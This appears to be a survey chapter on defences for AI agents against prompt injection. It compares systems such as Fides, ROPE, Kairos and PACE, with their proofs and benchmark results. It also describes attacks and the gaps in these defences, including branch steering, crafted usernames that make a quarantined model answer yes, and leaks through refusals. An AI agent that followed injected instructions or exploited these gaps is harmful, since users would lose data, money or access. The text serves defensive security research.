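In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) built attacks that supply false values or lead a program down the wrong branch, along with a few that try to add new actions. The attacks succeeded in 65 of 74 cases against the design of Foerster and colleagues, which separates the models, and in 67 of 74 against an ordinary agent. The separation made almost no difference here because most of the attacks didn't need to change the plan.

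The researchers' own system, COBRA, sets limits on each branch before the agent reads anything untrusted. It can restrict which sites the branch contacts, which operations it requests and which values it sends. COBRA checks the network request that a click produces, which has a clearer meaning than the click itself. In the researchers' full test, it stopped all 199 attacks and wrongly blocked 4 of 138 harmless runs.

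COBRA needs an approved description of a website to tell apart the operations on it. Without such descriptions, all 14 WASP attacks that used an unauthorised operation on a permitted site succeeded. With them, COBRA blocked these attacks and the five that contacted other sites. However, COBRA doesn't check whether the information used to choose a branch is true, so an attacker can still trigger a branch at the wrong time if the resulting request stays within the allowed limits.

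#### Showing the planner part of the screen

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) objects that a planner that sees nothing loses too much useful information. Its system, SA-CUA, hides the whole screen by default and then reveals the parts that only the site's operator or the application controls, such as menus and toolbars. The trust boundary runs between regions of the screen. The planner can respond to the revealed parts, but posts, messages and other text from outsiders stay hidden.

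In one test with attacks, SA-CUA completed 86.2% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for the CaMeL-based design, and no attack on SA-CUA succeeded. Its security depends on labelling the regions correctly. If it reveals a region that an outsider can write in, the attacker's text reaches the planner.

SA-CUA can also let the planner use a hidden value after checking it against a trusted source. Suppose the user wants a Python package for printing coloured text, and a forum post recommends termcolor. A component that hasn't seen the post works out which package names to expect, and ordinary code checks whether the recommended name is among them. An attacker can make this check fail but can't get an unexpected name through it. The method works only when a trusted source can supply the expected answer, and there may be no such source for a request like "do what John's email asks".

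## Labels on individual values

Fides, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, labels each field of a tool's result separately. It gives the planner the fields that are safe to read and hides the rest, which keeps the planner's context trusted.

### Hiding a field only when it would raise the label

Tools usually return structured data. A mailbox search, for example, returns a list of emails, each with a sender, a date, a subject and a body. Fides can attach a label to the whole list, to one email or to one field, and a label on a larger unit covers everything inside it.

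When a result arrives, the program compares the label of each part with the current label of the planner's context:

- If reading the part would leave the context's label unchanged, the planner sees it.
- If reading it would raise the context's label, the program stores the part in a variable, together with its label, and shows the planner only the variable's name.

A planner with a trusted context might therefore see an email's date but only a placeholder, such as #read_emails_0.subject, for its subject. The dual-LLM pattern described earlier would hide the date as well. Once the context is untrusted, another untrusted field can't lower its integrity further, so the program stops hiding such fields.

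The planner can use a variable in three ways. It can put the variable's name in a tool call, and the program substitutes the stored value just before the tool runs. The value keeps its own label, so a trusted call can have an untrusted argument. The planner can also query a quarantined model about the variable and specify the type of answer. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label is the join of the context's label and the labels of everything the quarantined model read. Finally, the planner can open the variable, which brings the text into the planner's context and raises the context's label.

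A planner can see the structure of a result even when its contents are hidden. In one of the paper's example runs, the user asks the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The planner can't read the channel names or the messages, but it can see how many entries each list has. One channel's list is empty, so the planner adds Alice there, using the variable that holds the channel's name. This is correct, but anyone who can post messages can change such a count, so the length of a list needs a label too if a decision depends on it.

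### Data-dependent tasks

Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the data before it can choose its next call. Costa and colleagues define these precisely. A task consists of a user's request, a set of tools and a set *D* of possible starting states, such as all the mailboxes the user might have. For each state *d*, let *S*(*d*) be the set of all sequences of tool calls, each ending in a final response, that complete the task. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

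⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *d* in *D*

Otherwise it is data-dependent. The definition matches the paper's examples only if an argument such as "the result of the first call" counts as the same argument whatever that result contains.

Three requests about email show the difference. In each of them, the agent starts by reading the top three emails, whose contents are untrusted.

The first request is to send the emails to someone as a Slack message. A running context label blocks this. Fides instead stores the emails in a variable and passes the variable to the messaging tool. When the planner chooses the call, it has read only the user's request, so the call is trusted.

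The second task is to send a summary of the emails. As in the dual-LLM pattern, a quarantined model writes the summary and the planner passes it on by name. The task is still data-independent, because the same three calls work for any mailbox. An attacker's email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, but couldn't change the recipient or add a call.

The third is to check whether any of the emails asks for a meeting and, if so, to create a calendar event. Some mailboxes require an event and others don't, so no single sequence works for all of them. Fides can handle the request like this:

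1. The planner asks the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request and specifies a yes-or-no answer.
2. It opens the variable containing the answer.
3. If the answer is yes, it asks the quarantined model for the event details in a fixed format.
4. It passes the details to the calendar tool without reading them.

At step 2, untrusted data enters the planner's context, and a strict policy would block the calendar call. To allow it, Fides can add the type of the answer to the label. Types have an order based on how much information they can carry:

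yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

A policy can then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would reject untrusted free text. This is a form of endorsement, based on the argument that a single bit cannot contain an instruction.

The percentages Costa and colleagues give for AgentDojo imply that the planner can complete 26 of the 97 tasks just by passing variables. Another 51 have a fixed sequence of calls but need a quarantined model to read something. The remaining 20, mostly in banking and Slack, are data-dependent.

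### Explicit secrecy

For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues show that their labelled agent loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Suppose that an agent follows a particular path, meaning a particular series of steps, and let *g* be the function that turns the data at the start of the path into the data at the end. Write *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ if two states contain the same public data, though their secrets may differ. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every path the agent can take,

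if *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂)

In other words, if the path stays the same, changing the secrets can't change anything public.

For example, if an agent copies a confidential salary into a public post, different salaries produce different posts, which violates explicit secrecy. But the agent described earlier, which visits a website only when a confidential file shows that a merger is going ahead, doesn't violate it, even though the visit reveals the merger. On the path with the visit, *g* records the same visit whatever the file contains, and on the other path it records none.

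The definition misses this because it compares states within each path but never compares one path with another. Noninterference does compare paths, but enforcing it would block most useful work after an agent had read a secret.

An attacker can exploit this kind of leak. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an outsider creates a shared page that mixes true and invented personal records and asks an agent to clean it up. The agent's refusals to delete some of the records reveal which ones are true, without the agent having to write down a secret. In tests with live Gmail and Notion services, the attack extracted 34.7% of the sensitive items from an agent that used a language model to look for privacy violations. It extracted none from an agent protected by FlowSeal, the paper's own system, which checks every call that writes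 or shares data. The tests compared FlowSeal only with prompt-based defences, so the result doesn't measure how Fides would perform.

### Three planners on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues compared three planners using GPT-4o, on the same tasks and with the same policies. The first kept one running label on its context. The second hid every untrusted field in a variable and could neither open the variables nor ask about them. The third, Fides, could do both. The table shows the percentage of user tasks each planner completed with no attacks and the policies on, averaged over five runs.

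| Suite | Context label | Hides everything untrusted | Fides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 37.0 | 48.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 73.0 | 44.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 37.5 | 56.25 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 20.0 | 35.2 | 47.6 |

Averaged equally across suites, Fides completed 50% of the tasks and the context-label planner completed 42%. Weighting the suites by their number of tasks widens the gap to about 52% versus 41%.

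The context-label planner did best on travel because the policies barely reduced the number of tasks it could complete there. Many travel tasks use tools that may run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data reaches the wrong person, and in these tasks no such data did. Hiding untrusted text from the planner therefore brought no benefit and made the tasks harder. Nearly all of them involve reading such text, such as hotel reviews, so Fides had to query the quarantined model and keep track of the variables, which GPT-4o often did badly. Even with the policies off, Fides completed only 50% of the travel tasks, compared with 70% for the planner that read everything.

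The planner that hid all untrusted data scored better than it should have. It couldn't read hotel ratings, but it sometimes guessed which hotel had the best ones. In a banking task, it identified a New Year's gift from the transaction date. It also got credit for some tasks where the correct response was to do nothing.

The researchers repeated the experiment with o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. The last column of this table shows the percentage of tasks that can be completed without reading the untrusted text, which is roughly the most the second planner should be able to complete without guessing.

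| Suite | Context label | Hides everything untrusted | Fides | Tasks that need no reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 48.0 | 26.0 | 64.5 | 47.5 |
| Travel | 75.0 | 4.0 | 68.0 | 0.0 |
| Banking | 37.5 | 33.8 | 56.2 | 18.7 |
| Slack | 17.1 | 17.1 | 54.3 | 19.0 |

Fides improved in every suite, most in travel, where it rose from 41% to 68%. Its average lead over the context-label planner grew from 8 to 16 percentage points, though it still scored lower than that planner on travel. The planner that hid everything untrusted did much worse with o1, probably because o1 guessed less often. The model had instructions to stop if it needed to see hidden data.

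In the Fides experiment, the policies for payments, password changes and bookings required the planner to have chosen the call in a trusted context, but did not check the labels on the arguments. Fides could therefore have paid the caterer in the workshop example using an account number that the quarantined model had found in the emailed invoice. A policy that required a trusted payee would have blocked the payment. The experiment mainly measures the benefit of keeping untrusted text out of the planner's context. A stricter policy on arguments would presumably have lowered Fides's utility.

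The labels also came partly from the benchmark, since the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This makes the comparison easy to reproduce, but a company deploying an agent wouldn't know in advance which fields attackers would use.

### Counting the injections by hand

Costa and colleagues also ran the three planners against an attack that names the agent's tools and specifies which calls to make. With the policies off, AgentDojo's automatic checks counted 160 successful injections against the basic planner and 23 against Fides. Fides was vulnerable because its planner could open a variable and follow the instructions inside, so the defence needs the policies as well.

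With the policies on, the checks still counted 18 successes against the context-label planner, 14 against the planner that hid everything untrusted and 3 against Fides. The researchers examined these by hand and reduced all three counts to zero. They gave three reasons:

- In one Slack attack, the benchmark recorded a success when the agent requested a forbidden call, even though the policy had stopped the call from running.
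- Some attacks asked for things the policy allowed, such as a calendar event with no other participants.
- Some attacks only changed the agent's answer, for instance by making it recommend a particular place to visit.

The first correction is right, since nothing happened. Whether the other two are right depends on what counts as an attack. The zeros show that no attack broke the policies, but an attack can affect the user without breaking them. A traveller who books a hotel because an attacker planted the recommendation has still been deceived. The results also depend on the text of the attack, which was written to make the planner call tools. An attacker who knew about Fides would be more likely to feed the quarantined model a false account number.

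### Is a yes-or-no answer safe to endorse?

Costa and colleagues proposed endorsing answers with a restricted type but didn't use forced output types in their experiment. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. Their quarantined model can return whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list the developer approved. They argue that none of these can contain an instruction, so the planner can read them safely.

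They built three agents. One shops online and receives each customer review as two scores from 0 to 10. Another schedules meetings and receives only a list of time slots from the other person's emails. The third fixes bugs and receives a category, an estimate of the size of the fix, and the files and line numbers that might be involved, instead of the bug report itself.

| Agent | Tasks completed without the defence | With it | Attacks succeeding without the defence | With it |
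|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents performed no worse, because a few numbers or time slots were enough for the task. The bug-fixing agent succeeded a third less often, because a category and a line number leave out much of the information in a bug report. Designing its format also took considerable trial and error.

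An answer's type doesn't always limit how much information it can carry. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists because a long list of numbers could spell out a sentence. A single whole number with no upper limit could encode the same sentence, so numbers need a limited range as well.

Yes-or-no answers add up in a similar way. Ten can select among 1,024 paths, as noted earlier, and 30 could select among 2³⁰, or about a billion. Five answers are enough to identify a letter of the alphabet, so a planner could reconstruct a six-letter word from 30 answers by asking about one letter at a time.

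The type labels in Fides don't register this accumulation. Joining a label with itself leaves it unchanged, so

yes/no ⊔ yes/no = yes/no

and a context containing 30 answers has the same label as a context containing one. A policy that accepts the label because it stands for one bit would also accept it after 30. Limiting the total requires a separate count, such as the budget of bits in *Trident*.

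Whether an attacker can use all 30 bits depends on how the agent queries the quarantined model. Suppose the agent sorts 30 emails and the attacker wrote one of them. If the model reads each email in a separate call, the attacker controls one answer. If it reads them all in one call, the attacker's email could influence every answer.

A limit on bits doesn't rule out harm either. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the code-hosting service GitLab. A user asks an agent to add stefan01 to a project as a developer. The agent searches for "stefan" and gets a list of usernames that it can't read. It asks the quarantined model whether the first username is stefan01 and accepts the first yes. An attacker could register a longer username that also starts with "stefan" and includes text that persuades the model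 to answer yes. The agent would then give the attacker access to the project.

The researchers found this weakness by asking a language model to imagine an attacker who could choose every answer, within the allowed types. Most of the attacks the model found would only have stopped the agent from finishing its task. The researchers suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering. In this example, ordinary code could also check whether each name exactly matches "stefan01".

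A yes-or-no answer is therefore safe to endorse when the user could accept either result. In the meeting task, a wrong answer at worst causes a missing or unwanted calendar event. An answer that decides who gets access to a project needs a second check, however few bits it contains.

### Endorsing the text itself

The planner can also ask the user to endorse a variable's full contents when it needs to open the variable. If the user agrees, the text becomes trusted and the context keeps its trusted label. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) added this option to Fides in a system called Prudentia, described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*.

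Endorsement can save a lot of prompts. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the planner opens the email without endorsement, the user has to approve ten separate calls, whereas endorsing the email first takes one decision. But if an attacker has hidden an eleventh item in the list and the user overlooks it, the planner will read it as trusted text, and the integrity policy won't stop the resulting action. Approving each call separately would give the user another chance to notice it.

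The planner in Prudentia also has access to the policy for each tool and the current label of its context. Before opening a variable, it must explain why it needs to and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. If none of those calls is consequential, it can open the variable without asking for endorsement.

Kolluri and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-5. Without human approvals, the context-label planner completed 43.4% of the tasks, Fides 57.1% and Prudentia 72.7%. When the planners could ask for help, Fides needed about 41 human decisions across all the tasks it completed, while Prudentia needed about 7. With GPT-4o, however, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approvals than Fides (42.5% against 50.3%), so the design seems to need a model that can plan around the policies.

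The researchers assumed that users would approve every request in these attack-free runs, so the results measure how many decisions the design saves users but not how often people would endorse a malicious email. With o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, Prudentia also used an average of about 31,900 input tokens per banking task, compared with 5,400 for Fides, although Prudentia could reuse most of its tokens from a cache.

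### Labels on regions of a web page

On a web page, labels can apply to regions of the screen, as they do in SA-CUA. Nikolić and colleagues' Untrusted Content Masking covers untrusted regions, such as customer reviews, with named placeholders before the agent sees the page. The agent can still use the trusted controls and follow the layout. To learn something from a hidden region, it asks a quarantined model, which can return a yes or no, a number within a set range, a date or a choice from at most ten options that the agent offers. The agent can ask about each region at most five times per task.

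The labels come from the structure of the page's code, in which reviews and comments usually have their own components. Nikolić and colleagues needed 15 to 30 rules per site to label GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com by hand. They assume the site's owner doesn't put attacks in the regions marked as trusted.

They tested three models on 100 tasks across ten websites they had built. The agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, but masking raised the typical cost per task by 5% to 84%. Around 15% of the tasks became cheaper, perhaps because the pages had less clutter.

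With masking, the agents still solved most of the 41 types of task in GitLab, but they failed when they needed free text, such as the name of a project's main contributor. When the quarantined model could return text that a user had approved, the agents did as well as they had without masking.

The researchers also strengthened the attacks from WASP and ran them against Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time without a defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt and never with masking. When the researchers deliberately labelled the issue description containing the attack as trusted, 6% succeeded. One wrong label therefore removed the guarantee and left the agent about as exposed as it was with only the warning.

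This makes automatic labelling risky. The researchers removed the text from each page's code before having a language model write the labelling rules from it, so that an attacker's words couldn't influence the model. Judging by their figures, the model missed none of the untrusted element types on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab.

#### Fixing how the answers may be used

Once the agent has received an answer from the quarantined model, nothing in Untrusted Content Masking controls what it does with it. Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, identify this as a gap and close it by having the planner decide how to use an answer before anyone reads the untrusted text. Their system works like this at each step:

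1. The program masks the untrusted regions of the screen.
2. The planner looks at the masked screen and writes a short program for the next action. The program states which questions to ask about the hidden regions and how the answers may affect the action.
3. An interpreter runs the program, and a quarantined model answers the questions.
4. A separate model finds the right button or field on the masked screen.
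5. The system inserts any hidden text into the action and carries it out.

If the untrusted content changes, it can affect the action only through

action = *f*(trusted content, *e*(untrusted content))

where *e* extracts the answers and *f* turns them into an action. The planner fixes both functions at step 2. For example, a shop owner might ask the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's description. The program says to type the review into the description field. If the review contains an instruction to change the title instead, the system copies that instruction into the description as ordinary text.

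Step 4 protects against a different attack, in which the agent chooses the right action but clicks in the wrong place. Choudhary and colleagues demonstrated it on Foerster and colleagues' design, where a vision model that sees the whole screen locates each button. When the task was to upvote a post, content planted on the page made the model return the position of another post's downvote button in four of five runs, although the program ran as planned.

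In 6,000 runs on 400 WebArena tasks with three recent models, Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of the tasks, an unprotected agent 55.12%, and the design of Foerster and colleagues 13.17%. Writing a new program for each action lets the planner respond to the trusted parts of the screen, which a program for the whole task can't do. Results differed widely between models. Secure-CUA beat the unprotected agent by 20.4 percentage points on one site with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but trailed it by 13.4 points in one test with Claude Opus 5. It also took about three times as long as the unprotected agent.

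Secure-CUA averaged 11 questions per task. About 48% required free text, which the planner can pass to a field without processing it. Untrusted Content Masking needs the user's approval to do this. The other 52% had restricted answers. There were about six such questions per task, far fewer than the 30 in the illustration above. But the limits apply to one action at a time. The planner receives the masked screen after each action, so an earlier answer can still affect its later programs.

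None of the 6,000 runs included an attack, so the claim that the system is secure depends on a proof. The proof assumes that every region has the right label, and the researchers wrote the labelling rules by hand. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the quarantined model's answers are true. If a program asks whether a username is stefan01 and adds the user when the answer is yes, a false yes will still give the wrong person access.

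## Checking each tool call and its arguments

Keeping untrusted text away from the planner makes some tasks harder and others impossible. Several defences instead let the model read everything and intervene only when it requests a consequential action. By then the model may already have followed an injected instruction, so the defence has to check the request without relying on the model's reasons for making it.

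### Permissions and expected plans

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, control an agent with a list of permissions that can change during the session. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on its arguments, such as sending Slack messages only to a user called alice. The program blocks any call that no rule covers. It updates the list like this:

1. Before the agent reads anything, a language model writes the first list from the user's request.
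2. After each tool call, a model decides whether the list may need to change. It sees the request and the call but not the result.
3. If a change may be needed, the model reads the result and proposes a new list.
4. A solver, which is software that can prove statements about logical formulas, checks whether the new list allows any call that the old one did not.

If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that a list *P* allows, the program adopts a new list *P′* automatically only when

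*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other change needs approval. Suppose the user asks the agent to do the tasks in Alice's weekly email, which include posting a summary of recent emails to Slack. The first list allows only a search for Alice's email, so reading other emails and posting to Slack need approval. If one of those emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the model that writes the rules may be fooled, but sending email would still be a new permission that needs approval.

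The approver has to distinguish Alice's request from the attacker's, and both arrive in tool results. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues had the program approve every expansion automatically, so the solver's check stopped nothing and the protection came from the model that wrote the rules.

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the agent's calls with an expected plan. Before the agent reads anything, a model works out the shortest sequence of tools that should complete the task, with a checklist of arguments for each. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London and an injected request tries to book one from London to New York, the arguments won't match the checklist, even though the tool is the same.

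DRIFT allows a call that departs from the plan if the tool only reads data. If the tool changes data or contacts someone else, a model judges whether the call serves the user's request. DRIFT adds approved calls to the plan and asks the user about the others. Another model removes conflicting instructions from each tool result before the agent stores it.

Reading can be harmful, since a web request can leak private data. DRIFT guards against this only if the model that sorts the tools puts web requests in one of the riskier groups.

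Progent and DRIFT both check the values of arguments but not where those values came from. This is a problem when the user hasn't supplied the value. If the right address is in an email that the agent hasn't read yet, a rule written in advance has to either allow any address, including an attacker's, or be based on a guess at the right one.

### Different requirements for different arguments

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, prove that a monitor with one label per tool can't handle calls that mix trusted and untrusted arguments. The theorem's monitor labels each tool high or low, blocks a call to a high tool if any argument is untrusted, and never blocks a call to a low tool.

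Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The body depends on the page, while the recipient comes from the user. If an injection on the page redirects the email, the recipient comes from the page too. The monitor blocks both the legitimate email and the attack if the label is high, and allows both if it is low.

The theorem rules out only a very simple monitor. Fan and colleagues also classify Fides and CaMeL as defences that evaluate each call as a whole, although both can set different requirements for a call's recipient and its body.

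PACT, a system by Fan and colleagues, gives each argument a role. A destination, a command or a password needs a trusted origin, while content such as the text of a report can come from outside. Assigning roles and origins automatically is error-prone. On 20 real tools, PACT's software got 87.1% of the roles and 77.4% of the origins right.

### How ROPE sets its rules

PACT attaches its requirements to the tool, so they stay the same whatever the user asks for. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes its requirements depend on the request. For example, one user may type a payee's account number, while another may ask the agent to take it from a particular person's email. ROPE treats the second request as permission to use that person's email as a source.

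The developer first prepares a fixed table for each set of tools. The table lists every tool that changes something or sends data out, the parameters through which an attacker could do harm, and a default rule for each parameter. In the tests, Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the tables and the researchers reviewed them.

The rules refer to three trusted origins:

- the user's request, along with identity details held by the platform, such as the user's own email address
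- content from a source that the user has named and the platform has authenticated
- the user's own records, such as a list of past orders, if attackers cannot write to them

Authentication alone is not enough for the second origin, because a signed advertisement may be authentic even though the user never asked the agent to act on it. The table below gives all the rules.

| Rule | Values it accepts |
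|---|---|
| PROMPT | Values in the request or the user's identity details |
| SOURCED | The same, plus values from a named source |
| RECORD | The same as PROMPT, plus values from the user's own records |
| CONST | One value, fixed from the request |
| ONEOF | Any value in a set fixed from the request |
| EXPLICIT | None |
| DEST | Any file path outside the stores for credentials and system files |
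| FREE | Any value |

For each task, ROPE then takes three steps:

1. A language model called the router reads the request, the table and trusted facts about the account, such as the user's contacts. It lists the sources the user named and replaces any default rule that doesn't suit the task.
2. As the agent works, ordinary software records the origin of everything it reads.
3. When the agent requests a tool in the table, ordinary software checks each sensitive argument against its rule and blocks the call if any of them fails.

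The router never reads tool results, so an injection can't influence the rules. The rules stay fixed for the whole task, but the agent can call tools in any order.

EXPLICIT is the default rule for irreversible actions such as deleting a code repository. The agent can delete a repository only if the request named it and the router therefore replaced EXPLICIT with CONST or ONEOF. ROPE can therefore protect tools that have no recipient or payee.

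The software in step 2 assigns trust based on which tool produced a text and which identity the platform attached to it, and ignores the wording. An email arrives with a verified sender. A file or web page usually arrives as one block that anyone may have written in, so the software treats it as untrusted even if the user named it. In an order history, the platform generates the order numbers but sellers write the product descriptions, so only the order numbers count as the user's own records.

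PROMPT, SOURCED and RECORD require the whole value to appear in a trusted text. Formally, a value *v* matches a text *c* if

*c* = *u* *v* *w*

where *u* doesn't end, and *w* doesn't begin, with a letter, a digit or one of the characters . _ @ + - : . A trusted mention of notevil.com therefore doesn't let the agent use evil.com. Taken literally, the definition also rejects an address with a full stop straight after it, as at the end of a sentence.

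### Sending Lily a summary

In one of the tests, the user says that Lily has emailed a link to a shared document. The agent has to download the document to a folder called /downloads, summarise it and email the summary back to her. The request contains neither the link nor Lily's address. With ROPE, the task goes like this:

1. The router lists Lily and the shared drive as named sources.
2. The agent reads Lily's email. The platform has verified the sender, so the email becomes a trusted text.
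3. The agent requests the download. The link satisfies SOURCED because it comes from a named source, and the folder satisfies DEST.
4. The agent reads the document, writes the summary and requests an email to lily.white@gmail.com. The address also comes from a named source, so ROPE allows the call.

DRIFT failed the same task. Its checklist, written before the agent had read anything, contained a guessed address, lily@domain.com. DRIFT rejected the real address, and the summary went to the guessed one.

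Now suppose the document contains an instruction to send the summary to a stranger. ROPE would block the stranger's address because the document's text is untrusted. But the attacker could instead ask the agent to include a malicious link in the summary. The table has no rule for the body of an email, so ROPE would let the agent send Lily the link.

A user who names a source is in effect endorsing it in advance. In the workshop session, the caterer's account number came from an outsider's email, so the payment would be blocked however finely trust was labeled. ROPE could allow it if the user had named the caterer and the number was in the body of an email from the caterer's verified address. But a criminal who had broken into the caterer's mailbox could then supply a false number.

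### What ROPE proves

Ma and colleagues call a parameter origin-guarded if its rule for the task is PROMPT, SOURCED or RECORD. Their main proposition is that a value found only in content an attacker could write never reaches an origin-guarded parameter. It rests on three assumptions:

- **Origin integrity:** the platform's identity stamps are truthful, and anything the software treats as the user's own record really is the user's data.
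- **Record integrity:** whenever ROPE checks a call, those records contain only values with a trusted origin.
- **Complete enumeration:** the table includes every tool that changes something and every parameter that could carry harm.

The proof traces an accepted value to its source. Complete enumeration means ROPE checked the value, and the check passes only if the value appears whole in an accepted text. If that text is the request or the user's identity details, the value is already trusted. If it comes from a named source, origin integrity means the source actually wrote it. If it is one of the user's records, record integrity means the value has a trusted origin.

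Record integrity is the hardest assumption to maintain, because the agent can change the records as it works. If it paid an attacker once, the attacker's account number would appear in the list of past payments, and the agent could reuse it for a later payment.

Ma and colleagues prevent this with a condition on every tool that writes to a record. Each value the tool writes must come from the platform or from a parameter whose rule is at least as strict as every rule that later uses that record. The records start clean, and each permitted call adds only values that have passed a strict enough check, so by induction the records stay clean. Developers can check the condition before deployment.

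A second proposition is that changing only the untrusted text of an injection doesn't change ROPE's decision about any given value. The wording can still affect which calls the agent attempts.

### What the proof leaves open

The main proposition covers where a value appears, not how the agent chose it. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a budget to Ana and an agenda to Ben, and gives both addresses. An injection could make the agent send the budget to Ben, and ROPE would accept the call. An injection could also cause a call the user never wanted, if every sensitive argument passed its check.

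Some arguments that could cause harm have no rule. For the benchmarks' payment tools, the tables list only the recipient, so an injection could raise the amount paid to a legitimate payee. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that text the agent writes and numbers it calculates are hard to check by origin, because they may not appear in any source.

The same requirement can block correct work. If the agent calculates the right value from trusted information, ROPE still rejects it unless a trusted text contains that exact value.

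In tests with a fixed attack text, 51 attacks succeeded against ROPE across two benchmarks and all the models. Of these, 23 affected only the agent's answer to the user, such as a hotel recommendation. Another 21 put harmful content in a call that ROPE had rightly allowed, such as a phishing link in a message to a colleague. In the other 7, the user had let the agent take a sensitive value from content that anyone could write.

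In tests without attacks, 215 runs failed, and ROPE blocked at least one call in 96 of them. In 83 of those 96 runs, the value the task needed appeared only in content an attacker could have written. One user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it by following the instructions inside. The account number was only in the bill, so ROPE refused the payment.

The router can also make mistakes, even though it reads only trusted text. As the router, Claude Opus 4.8 loosened 2 default rules over 60 tasks, while Gemini-3-Flash loosened 67. A developer can forbid the router from loosening any default rule. That restriction stopped every attack in the router tests, but agents with the cheaper routers completed fewer tasks.

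### Kairos at the system boundary

Kairos, which Hempel and colleagues built around an agent's virtual machine, can't see how a value passed through the model. It sees only what enters and leaves the machine, so it has to work out labels again at that boundary. It keeps a set *T* of the values that have arrived from trusted sources. An outgoing value *x* counts as derivable from *T* if

norm(*x*) = norm(*t*) for some *t* in *T*

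where norm puts a value into lower case and removes its spaces. In practice, "derivable" therefore means almost identical. The operator declares the trusted sources in advance, whereas ROPE's router chooses named sources for each task.

Kairos first refuses anything that an explicit rule forbids. It then releases an action if the values that steer the action are derivable and the destination may receive any sensitive data being sent. It checks for sensitive data by looking for fragments of that data anywhere in the outgoing content. This looser match makes sense because missing a secret would leak it, whereas missing a trusted value only delays the action.

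Kairos holds the remaining actions instead of refusing them. In one of the paper's examples, an online guide tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the project. Many projects use such scripts legitimately. Kairos puts the script in a copy of the files that only the agent can see. When the script runs and tries to send out a private key, Kairos blocks the request and discards the script.

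It can also hold a request that changes something on another system while the agent continues with a placeholder reply. But a request to fetch a web page needs an immediate decision, because the agent needs the page's contents.

The language model that decides whether to release held actions receives the user's request, the origins of the values and the untrusted text behind the action. It can't overturn a refusal, but an attacker can try to persuade it to release a held action.

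The table shows results on three benchmarks, in percent. AutoDojo uses AgentDojo tasks with an attacker that rewrites each injection over six rounds. The utility figures are for runs without attacks.

| Benchmark and agent model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Kairos | Utility, no defence | Utility, Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0 | 2.7 | 82.7 | 85.1 |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8 | 1.7 | 53.3 | 51.7 |
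| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4 | 8.8 | 66.7 | 65.3 |

Kairos holds actions that its policy can't justify and has a model decide whether to approve them. When Hempel and colleagues made it refuse every held action on AgentDojo, attack success stayed about the same but utility fell to 42.7%, so half of the completed work had depended on the model's approvals. On AutoDojo, the attacks that still succeeded targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the model treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

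These tests didn't use the virtual machine because the benchmarks simulate their tools. The researchers converted each tool call into an event and declared which argument held the destination. A deployed monitor would see file changes and network requests without those labels, so the results provide little evidence of how well the policy would interpret them.

### PACE: permissions and provenance together

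*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies two checks to each tool call. In the first, software turns the user's request into permissions with limits, such as on purpose, resources, arguments and budget. It then works out what the call would change and requires a valid permission for each change.

The second check uses provenance. PACE keeps a graph of how data has moved between tools. If untrusted or secret data could reach an unsafe effect along a path in the graph, PACE looks for the least disruptive way to cut the path, which usually means blocking the call.

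In the certified version the researchers describe, the final action must keep the cut and pass the permission check. The version they tested can restore a call that the provenance check blocked if the permission check approves it, and can apply predefined repairs without checking the result again. The proof that untrusted data can't reach an unsafe effect through the graph doesn't cover restored calls.

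Across eight benchmarks and three models, the tested version had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. On AgentDojo's most successful type of attack, it reduced the rate from 48% to 0% with Qwen-3.8-27B and from 100% to 8.1% with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Utility fell by at most three percentage points on any full benchmark.

A separate experiment with Qwen on 1,167 cases shows which check did the work. The figures are percentages.

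| Checks in use | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDojo utility | AgentDyn attack success | AgentDyn utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 66.7 |
| Provenance only | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Permissions only | 0.0 | 64.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 |
| Full tested version | 0.0 | 67.2 | 0.0 | 33.3 |

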